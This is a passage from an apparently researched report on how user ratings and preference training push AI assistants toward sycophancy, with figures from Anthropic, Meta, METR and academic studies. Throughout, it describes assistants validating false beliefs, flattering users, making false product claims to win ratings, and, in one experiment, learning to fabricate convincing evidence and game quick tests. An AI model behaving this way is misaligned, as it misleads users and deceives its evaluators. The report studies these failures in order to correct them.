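- In *value judgment distortion*, the user relies on the assistant to decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- In *action distortion*, the user hands over personal decisions, for example by asking for every message in a romance and sending it unchanged.

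AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with no bearing on these risks, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. If a user feared a rare disease because of common symptoms, and Claude explained that many conditions cause them and suggested seeing a doctor, the rating for reality distortion would be "none". If Claude simply confirmed the user's diagnosis, it would be "severe". In a test against human judgments, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

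Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, by Anthropic's estimate. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. The ratings describe potential harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

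Sharma and colleagues studied what users thought of such conversations using a separate set of 563,612 conversations, collected between October 2024 and November 2025, in which the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher in conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks.

This is not surprising, since users had usually asked for the behaviour that worried the researchers. A man who asks for a text message to his ex-girlfriend and gets a fluent one has reason to press thumbs-up, whether or not he should send it. Some of the behaviour may also be harmless. In a separate test with invented conversations, the study's AI grader flagged a reply that told an exhausted, hungry user to eat something and then work for 45 minutes, although the user had begged the assistant to decide. It rated a reply that gave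 much the same advice but left the decision to the user more highly, though many people would be grateful for either.

The timing of the ratings may explain part of the difference. Across all conversations, the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. The worrying conversations also became more common, particularly after May 2025, so they came disproportionately from months when users were rating everything more favourably. The average from June to October 2025 was about 83%, so timing alone could put these conversations up to about three percentage points above the average for the whole period. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, but they used that whole-period average for comparison. They also had no record of how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

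### Signs of regret

Some conversations contained evidence that the user had already acted on Claude's advice or adopted a false belief. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then came back to say that they regretted it and that the words had not sounded like them. Some of these users had lost the relationship. Others had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and had ended friendships or prepared public announcements as a result.

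Users gave a much lower share of thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that were not their own. The share was higher than average when users had adopted false beliefs. Anthropic describes the low ratings as a reversal of the approval that users give in the moment.

That description is stronger than the evidence, because the ratings came from different people in different conversations, and nobody tracked one user from approval to regret. The low ratings also follow partly from the method. The classifier often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, such as saying that the assistant made them do something stupid, and users who say this are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Similarly, one sign of a false belief was a user thanking Claude for opening their eyes, which probably favoured high ratings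 in those cases. The ratings support the narrower conclusion that a company can learn from feedback about harm that users recognise, but not about harm that they mistake for insight.

Users very rarely showed regret. In the December sample, about 270 of 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. The true number is probably higher, because users may not return to the conversation to say that a message they sent ended a friendship, and those who now believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to complain.

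### A model made for voters

A company that knows what raters reward can build a model to provide it. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on Arena, then called LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed this was the Maverick model they could download. But according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public version lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

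The site responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons, including the requests, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Length and formatting had also raised scores in PRISM, where the raters were paid participants instead of volunteers.

Meta had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". It said it was changing its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible, and would add the public version to the leaderboard.

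That version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a post that put it in 32nd place. The ranking site decided to score only this unmodified version in future.

The fall from second place to 32nd may reflect only a modest difference in votes, because a model on this leaderboard can rank many places above another while winning only a slight majority of votes against it. The two versions may also have differed in more than style, so the drop does not measure how much voters like emoticons. The public version ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on a general index of AI capability, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Epoch's list contains different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but they suggest that second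 place depended a good deal on qualities that tests of ability do not measure.

Voters may have had good reason to prefer the livelier model, since a cheerful, detailed answer can suit a casual question. But they judged answers one at a time, and nobody checked whether they would still like the style after a month of using it for work emails. The episode is good evidence that a developer can gain votes with a model that differs from the one it gives the public, but poor evidence that people would have rejected the experimental model if Meta had released it.

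### People who give no rating

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes the Arena's voters as a community of "model enthusiasts". Someone who compares chatbots for fun may enjoy novelty more than a person who wants a tax form explained. The Claude ratings come from a broader public, but only from users who chose to press a button. Sharma and colleagues warn that these users may differ from others. They may be more likely to respond when an answer is notably good or bad.

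A modest difference in who responds can change the results considerably. Suppose 80% of the ratings a company receives are positive. If satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to leave a rating, only 67% of users are satisfied, but if dissatisfied users are twice as likely to leave one, 89% are. The company cannot distinguish these cases by collecting more ratings of the same kind, because those would also leave out the people who don't respond.

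The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of conversation. People who feel close to an assistant may be more likely to give it a thumbs-up, and people who dislike being told what to do may leave without rating anything. Either habit would raise the share of positive ratings for conversations in which users depend on Claude, even if most people who had such conversations did not like them.

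PRISM largely avoids this problem because its participants scored every opening answer they received. But they had volunteered for paid online studies, and only about a third of them took part again in PRISM-X. Those who came back may have been more interested in AI than the rest. The PRISM ratings also come from conversations with 2023 models, which gave very short answers. PRISM-X used newer models, but they were still much less capable than the assistants people use in late 2026.

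Researchers outside the AI companies have few ways around these limits. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often use their studies to answer their own questions, and that public datasets contain more casual use than is typical. In spring 2026, it let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude data.

None of these records connects a rating with what the person did afterwards. PRISM recorded what people said during the study, but not whether they later used a model they had scored highly. PRISM-X asked the same people how often they used AI, but it tested models made for the experiment that participants could not adopt. Anthropic's records come from a product that people can return to, but the researchers examined each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they could not tell whether a user who pressed thumbs-up came back.

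## Judgments made before and after the answer is used

People who rate an answer straight after reading it have to guess how useful it will be. To test those guesses, researchers ask again once the outcome is known, or measure something the rating ought to predict, such as how long a task took. In a simulated shop and in a small trial of everyday chatbot use, later ratings were often lower. But a group of programmers still had a mistaken impression of their AI tools after many hours of use, so asking later does not always correct an error.

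### Ratings based on a forecast

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. Only the shop's chatbot has the specifications. If it says that no set qualifies, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. If it claims that one does, the customer buys that set. The purchase would be worth 1 if the claim were true, but it is worth −1 because the claim is false.

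If the customer rates the chatbot before the television arrives, the rating depends on a forecast:

Expected value = sum of (probability the customer gives each outcome) × (value of that outcome)

A customer who is 95% sure that the claim is true expects a payoff of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, so the false claim earns a higher rating than the truth. Training on such ratings makes false claims more likely. A chatbot can raise its ratings by helping customers choose better or by making them more optimistic. To stop rewarding optimism, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed collecting the rating after the customer has seen the outcome. The customer would then compare −1 with 0 and prefer the honest chatbot.

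Real outcomes can take months and may harm people, so the method simulates them. Its name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and it works as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K.
3. The customer sees the outcome and picks the shop that gave better service.
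4. The researchers train the chatbot on these picks.

The simulator can make mistakes without encouraging deception, because what the chatbot told the customer does not affect the simulated outcome of a given purchase.

During training, the AI model Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the simulator. As a check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of shops, and the AI's preference matched the majority's in all ten. Liang and colleagues trained small open models on 10,000 comparisons, using either immediate or hindsight picks. They trained with both the PPO algorithm, which uses a reward model as in standard RLHF, and the DPO algorithm, which adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons.

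The table gives results for simulated customers, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. True utility is 1 if the customer gets the required feature at the lowest available price, and less if they pay more. It is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature.

| Algorithm and type of pick | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
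| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet their satisfaction was almost perfect. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction but made utility positive. With PPO, utility was still positive, at 0.12, when a much smaller model ran the simulations.

The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

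| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate picks | Chatbot trained on hindsight picks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they would have been little help to a company choosing between the chatbots. The hindsight ratings differed by more than a point.

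This experiment was an easy test for delayed judgment. Participants spent about five minutes on the task and none of their own money. The "outcome" was a product specification that was already settled when the chatbot described it, so luck played no part, and a disappointed buyer could tell which claim had been false. The experiment is good evidence that people can recognize false statements of fact in hindsight, but weaker evidence about how they judge advice to change careers, where the outcome depends on many things besides the advice.

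Hindsight also can't reveal what the customer never finds out. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight judgments mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable as promised. Someone who learned only that would have no reason to complain about the extra $180.

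### Asking again in everyday use

Gebreegziabher and colleagues used their browser extension, BITE, to have people rate their own conversations a second time when related emails arrived. An AI model sorts conversations and emails into nine topics, such as travel or homework. An email counts as related if it is on the same topic as a conversation and more than half of all the different words across the two texts appear in both.

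The extension recorded 182 conversations from the eight participants, who rated 71 of them twice. The table shows how the second ratings differed from the first.

| Quality | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
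| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Ratings of all five qualities became less favourable on balance, but only the change in trust was statistically significant. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. The p-value for clarity, 0.068, also reflects how little data there was. It would have been tiny if 29 separate people had all lowered their ratings. The usual approximation gives 0.068 when four people all move in the same direction, which suggests that the test compared people, not individual ratings, and that only about half of the participants changed their minds about clarity.

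Homework accounted for 69% of the recorded conversations, so the results provide little evidence about personal advice, where flattery is more of a concern. The trial also had no group who rated the same answers again without a related email. Some decline is likely in any second round, because an answer that first got the top score cannot rise. The study's questions may also have created doubts, since participants answered daily questions about trust and reliance, and the second prompt asked whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

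The interviews give clearer evidence that later information can change a judgment for good reason. One participant, completely confident in ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, emailed colleagues about it. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed, and another source confirmed this. Another participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several research papers and raised the rating for accuracy. Neither participant could have made these corrections by thinking harder about the answer at the time.

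### Code that people accept and code that helps

In programming, researchers can compare opinions with results by testing whether code works and timing how long it took to write. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks. Some had no AI, and the others had one of seven models, all now long outdated. The models either suggested code as people typed or answered questions in a chat window.

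The table compares three of them. The times combine both kinds of help, while the acceptance rates apply only to suggestions made during typing. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.19 |

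People rated CodeLlama-34b lowest and accepted its suggestions least often, although it seems to have saved them almost as much time as GPT-3.5. Its saving was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.12). But in the chat window, people copied code from CodeLlama-34b's replies no more often than from the smaller CodeLlama-7b's, and they finished tasks 22.8% faster with it, a significant difference.

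Participants complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'. A programmer may reasonably dislike these things even if the work gets done sooner. The ratings were still of some use, since GPT-3.5 did best on all three measures, and three models are too few to establish how often ratings and results conflict.

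Whether programmers kept the code was more informative than whether they accepted it. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly laid out, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code remained unchanged after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, in line with the time each model saved. Ranking the two CodeLlama models by acceptances alone would have put them in the wrong order.

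### Felt and measured speed

Sixty seconds is still a short delay. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which people judged their tools after much longer use. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

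Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had saved them 20%. In fact they took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% range from 2% to 39%.

The measured times came from the programmers' own records of each task, so their general impression contradicted those records. Yet their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take were fairly accurate, with correlations of around 0.6. They probably misjudged the effect of AI because nobody did the same task both with and without it. Each programmer did about 15 tasks, some lasting minutes and others hours, and a difference of 19% is hard to notice among tasks that vary so much.

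Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting and checking the results. Some said this took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Many kept using Cursor, which would be a sensible choice for someone who cares more about effort than speed. Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

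People can also underestimate the help they get. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot in which programmers did a short, self-contained task 56% faster with AI but thought they had been about 35% faster. Overestimates seem more common in the wider literature. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes a gap of about 70 percentage points between the largest gains, reported by users and vendors, and the lowest independently measured effects. Misjudgment does not explain the whole gap, because the studies measured different things. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that randomised trials in workplaces have also produced conflicting results on whether AI increases the number of code changes that programmers complete.

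The slowdown may no longer exist, because the tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, though the range of uncertainty around each estimate included a small slowdown. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also describes holding back important or daunting tasks, so that trial may have understated AI's benefits too.

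Those who declined gave up $50 an hour, which is stronger evidence that they preferred AI than a survey answer would be. But it doesn't show how much faster AI made them. The programmers in the first trial also believed AI was helping, and they were wrong about its effect on their speed.

The answer also depends on what people are asked. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. When respondents were asked about the value of their work, the median gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher who builds an attractive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster but added little value if nobody needed it. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. They may have been better at judging AI's effect, or they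 may have overcorrected.

### Errors in later judgments

The programmers learned too little from experience, but people can also learn too much from it. Suppose an assistant recommends the 7:40 train to someone with a job interview because that train is nearly always on time. That day the train breaks down, and the traveller misses the interview. A one-star rating that evening would be understandable, but the advice was good, and the five stars the traveller might have given it the night before would have been fairer.

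Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to judge medical decisions and gambles after telling them how each had turned out. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Almost half of those in the first experiment still rated the same decision more highly when it had ended well. That experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and found a bias in the same direction.

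Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know an outcome think it was more likely than they would have thought beforehand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes it from outcome bias, which changes people's verdict on a decision rather than their estimate of the odds. A traveller with hindsight bias might insist that the train was obviously going to fail and that any competent assistant would have known. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether their participants' second ratings reflected better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias.

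Luck is less of a problem for training an assistant than for judging a single answer. If 1,000 travellers take the 7:40 and 950 arrive on time, the average rating will still be high. But averages can hide rare disasters. Investment advice that pays well for 98 people in 100 and ruins the other two would average 4.92 stars if the lucky ones gave it five and the ruined ones gave it one. It would beat cautious advice that everyone rates at four. Asking people to choose between two answers has the same weakness, since the risky advice would win 98 comparisons in 100. Waiting for the outcome before collecting ratings doesn't help if the scale can't record how bad the outcome was.

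Memory is another source of error. The programmers had to sum up weeks of varied work in one number. BITE helped its users remember by showing them the old conversation, and some said their browsing history reminded them of what they had looked up and considered. Without such reminders, a person may judge the assistant in general instead of the particular answer.

People see only what happened after the advice they took, even if they remember it perfectly. A woman whose cover letter gets no interviews cannot tell whether a blunter reply from the assistant would have got her an interview or whether the other applicants were better. Researchers can find out by giving similar people different assistants and comparing the groups. Only such a comparison could reveal the slight fall in social satisfaction in the three-week trial of personal advice.

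## What reward models learn from short-term approval

Training an assistant on immediate ratings makes higher-scoring replies more common, even when they score only slightly higher, so a mild preference for flattery among raters can lead the assistant to flatter habitually. How strong the habit gets depends on whom the company asks for ratings, what else it rewards and how the assistant behaved before this training.

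### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Reward models commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, called its reward, and the gap between two rewards determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and A wins more often the further its reward exceeds B's. When developers fit a reward model, they look for scores that, when put into the formula, roughly reproduce the raters' choices.

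If raters compare a flattering reply with a frank one and pick the flattering one 60% of the time, the flattering reply is 1.5 times as likely to win as to lose. Its reward is then higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.405.

The developer then trains the assistant on these rewards. The symbol β stands for the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If the assistant has only these two styles of reply, the best balance between reward and penalty is:

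New odds = old odds × exp(reward difference/β)

The odds of a flattering reply are its probability divided by the probability of a frank one. If the assistant flatters users in 20% of its replies before training, the odds are 0.25. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. This raises them to 14.4, so the assistant now flatters users in about 94% of its replies.

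If the developer uses consequential choices instead, and people pick the flattering reply only 48% of the time, the reward difference is −0.08 and the share of flattering replies falls from 20% to about 10%. The table shows how the result depends on the penalty.

| Penalty (β) | Flattering replies after training on ratings (60% pick flattery) | Flattering replies after training on choices (48% pick flattery) |
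| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 10% |

The two assistants would be hard to tell apart under a heavy penalty, but under a light one, a 12-point gap between ratings and choices produces one assistant that nearly always flatters and another that seldom does.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that the assistant has exactly two styles, that the reward model fits the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training continues until it reaches the best possible balance. In practice, replies differ in accuracy, length and much else, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and developers have limited computing power.

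Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed more varied replies. They prove that training increases flattery when flattering replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies the assistant already gives. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how often the assistant flattered users before training. If the assistant in the example had done so in only one reply in 1,000, the same training would have raised the share to about 5%, not 94%.

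They also prove that flattery can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 85% of flattering replies are charming and beat a frank reply 70% of the time, while the other 15% are so grovelling that they win once in 200 comparisons. Flattery wins about 60% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is slightly below that of frankness, because losing almost every comparison lowers a reply's reward more than winning 70% of them raises it. Very light training would make flattery slightly rarer, but stronger training would make it more common by removing the grovelling replies and keeping the charming ones.

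### What raters reward

The 60% in the example is close to the figure in some real sets of comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by researchers at Meta, graded how much each reply validated the user in three sets of human comparisons. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the more validating reply won.

| Who compared the replies | Preferred reply more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Wins for the more validating reply, without ties |
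| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

If the formula applied exactly, with the same starting point and a β of 0.1, training on either of the first two sets would produce validating replies about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for the third. A company's choice of raters could therefore matter as much as its choice of training method.

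Users are often right, so replies to mistaken claims are a better test of whether people prefer flattery. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Arena visitors favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less validating one by 2.3 points. The two groups judged different requests and different models under different instructions, so the contrast may not reflect a difference in their values. Still, it is a good reason not to treat "human preference" for flattery as one fixed amount.

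*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and then estimated how each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. The effect of matching beliefs is therefore modest in the data, but the worked example shows how training could enlarge it.

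The same project tested whether people can tell a persuasive falsehood from a correction. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write replies that agreed with them, keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred a reply that explained why the user was wrong, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were judging a stranger's mistake rather than defending their own opinion, so at least some of their errors probably came from not knowing the answer, and adding more raters of the same kind would not supply that knowledge.

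### Where reward models differ from raters

A reward model can also learn to score answers in ways its raters would not. Its scores can differ from users' ratings on refusals, as the earlier comparison of refusal styles found, and also on writing style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, lists and headings, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to produce pairs that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's preference with the scores from four open reward models.

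The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Reward models and people agreed much more about lists and headings, which both strongly favoured.

The jargon result suggests how such habits arise. In these reward models' training data, when only one of two replies contained jargon, annotators picked it 54.4% of the time. The replies with jargon may have been better in other ways, for instance because they came from a more knowledgeable model. People usually disliked jargon when it was the main difference between two answers, but the reward models had apparently learned to treat it as a sign of quality.

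For sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did, or slightly less often. General AI models acting as judges favoured it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A company that replaced its raters with such judges to save money might therefore end up with a more flattering assistant.

People and reward models can favour flattering replies at similar overall rates but differ on particular replies. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. If people and a reward model each chose the flattering version half the time, independently of each other, their choices would differ on 50%. The reward models were therefore not much better than chance at identifying which flattering replies people would like, although the people also disagreed among themselves.

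Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training examples. They took pairs in which neither reply had a particular fault, had GPT-4o add the fault to the rejected reply, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the preferred one higher. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Performance on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

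For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The correction made the reward models favour flattery less often than people do. This is an error by the researchers' measure, but a developer who thinks people favour flattery too much might want it.

Shapira and colleagues tested open reward models on questions that included a user's factual mistake. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. For each question, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies had a higher average reward on about 30–40% of questions. Corrections scored higher on the rest, so these reward models did not favour agreement in general.

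They then simulated training by having an assistant write several replies to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest. The researchers had measured the reward gaps on another model's replies, so this was a fair test of whether the gaps predict how an assistant behaves when its replies are selected for high reward. An assistant that had gone through full RLHF was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

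One remedy based on the theory is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. In the example with two styles, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the raters' preference and leave flattery at 20%. But the developer needs an automatic way to detect such agreement, and the assistant could learn during training to exploit whatever the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty in training.

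An AI judge's instructions can introduce flattery even if nobody intends it. The Meta researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. For "social harmony", Claude wrote that the judge should reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained one small Llama model with each set of instructions and another with a set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps of training, the models trained for the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposite values.

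The gap had been only 0.3 points after ten steps, so longer training might have widened it. But the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that kind-sounding instructions can cause the problem, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

### Approval without accuracy

Besides flattering raters, a model can please them by sounding right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve set problems. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

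| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | A reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A reward model built from Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

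The share of correct answers barely rose. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' quick tests. People judging the questions earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to be accurate. They made errors because they had too little time to find the faults.

This experiment is now much weaker evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They suggest that these bugs may explain a large part of the findings. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

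They corrected only one experiment, so the other two are in doubt but not refuted. The bugs also concern how the models came to write misleading answers, but people did approve more of those answers, whatever produced them. The study is therefore still useful evidence that hurried judges can miss persuasive errors, but it is a poor guide to how often RLHF makes a model produce them.

### Flattery that was there before the ratings

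If raters' approval were the main source of sycophancy, training on preferences should make models much more sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. In one of their three tests, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to take a side on a question of politics, philosophy or AI research. The table shows how often the model took the user's side. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would score around 50%.

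| Model | After learning to predict text | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Every model already tended to agree with the user before it was trained as an assistant, perhaps because people who describe their politics in ordinary text tend to express matching opinions afterwards. Preference training clearly affected this tendency only in Tülu 3. The largest increase in OLMo 3 came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check and involved no ratings.

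Across the three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the preference data for all three models, the winning replies activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the losing ones. But the example answers activated it about as strongly on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them.

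These results do not rule out a role for human preferences. More capable models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote many of the example answers. If one company's raters favoured agreement, another company's assistant could therefore learn it from copied answers. The three models are also much smaller than leading assistants, and their developers may have chosen preference data with unusual care.

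Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. A wrong answer attributed in the question to the user or someone else influenced every model, including those trained only to predict text. These early models also gave more weight to a professor than to a person described as usually wrong, which is often sensible.

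The other kind appeared only after later training. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the early models mostly kept their answer, while every later version abandoned it more often. If the user named an alternative, most later models abandoned answers they had held firmly about as readily as answers they had barely favoured, so they seem to have been complying out of habit more than reconsidering the evidence.

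Yang and colleagues, however, reported that the early models often abandoned correct answers when simulated users disagreed with them. These users gave reasons and citations along with their objections, which may explain the discrepancy. A model that has only learned to predict text may change its answer when given a false citation but not when a user merely expresses doubt.

Sycophancy can thus arise without training on ratings, but such training could still increase it or fail to remove it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested Anthropic's Claude 2 and found that some forms of sycophancy became more common during reinforcement learning, while others were present from the start and persisted. The researchers reasoned that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out.

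### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

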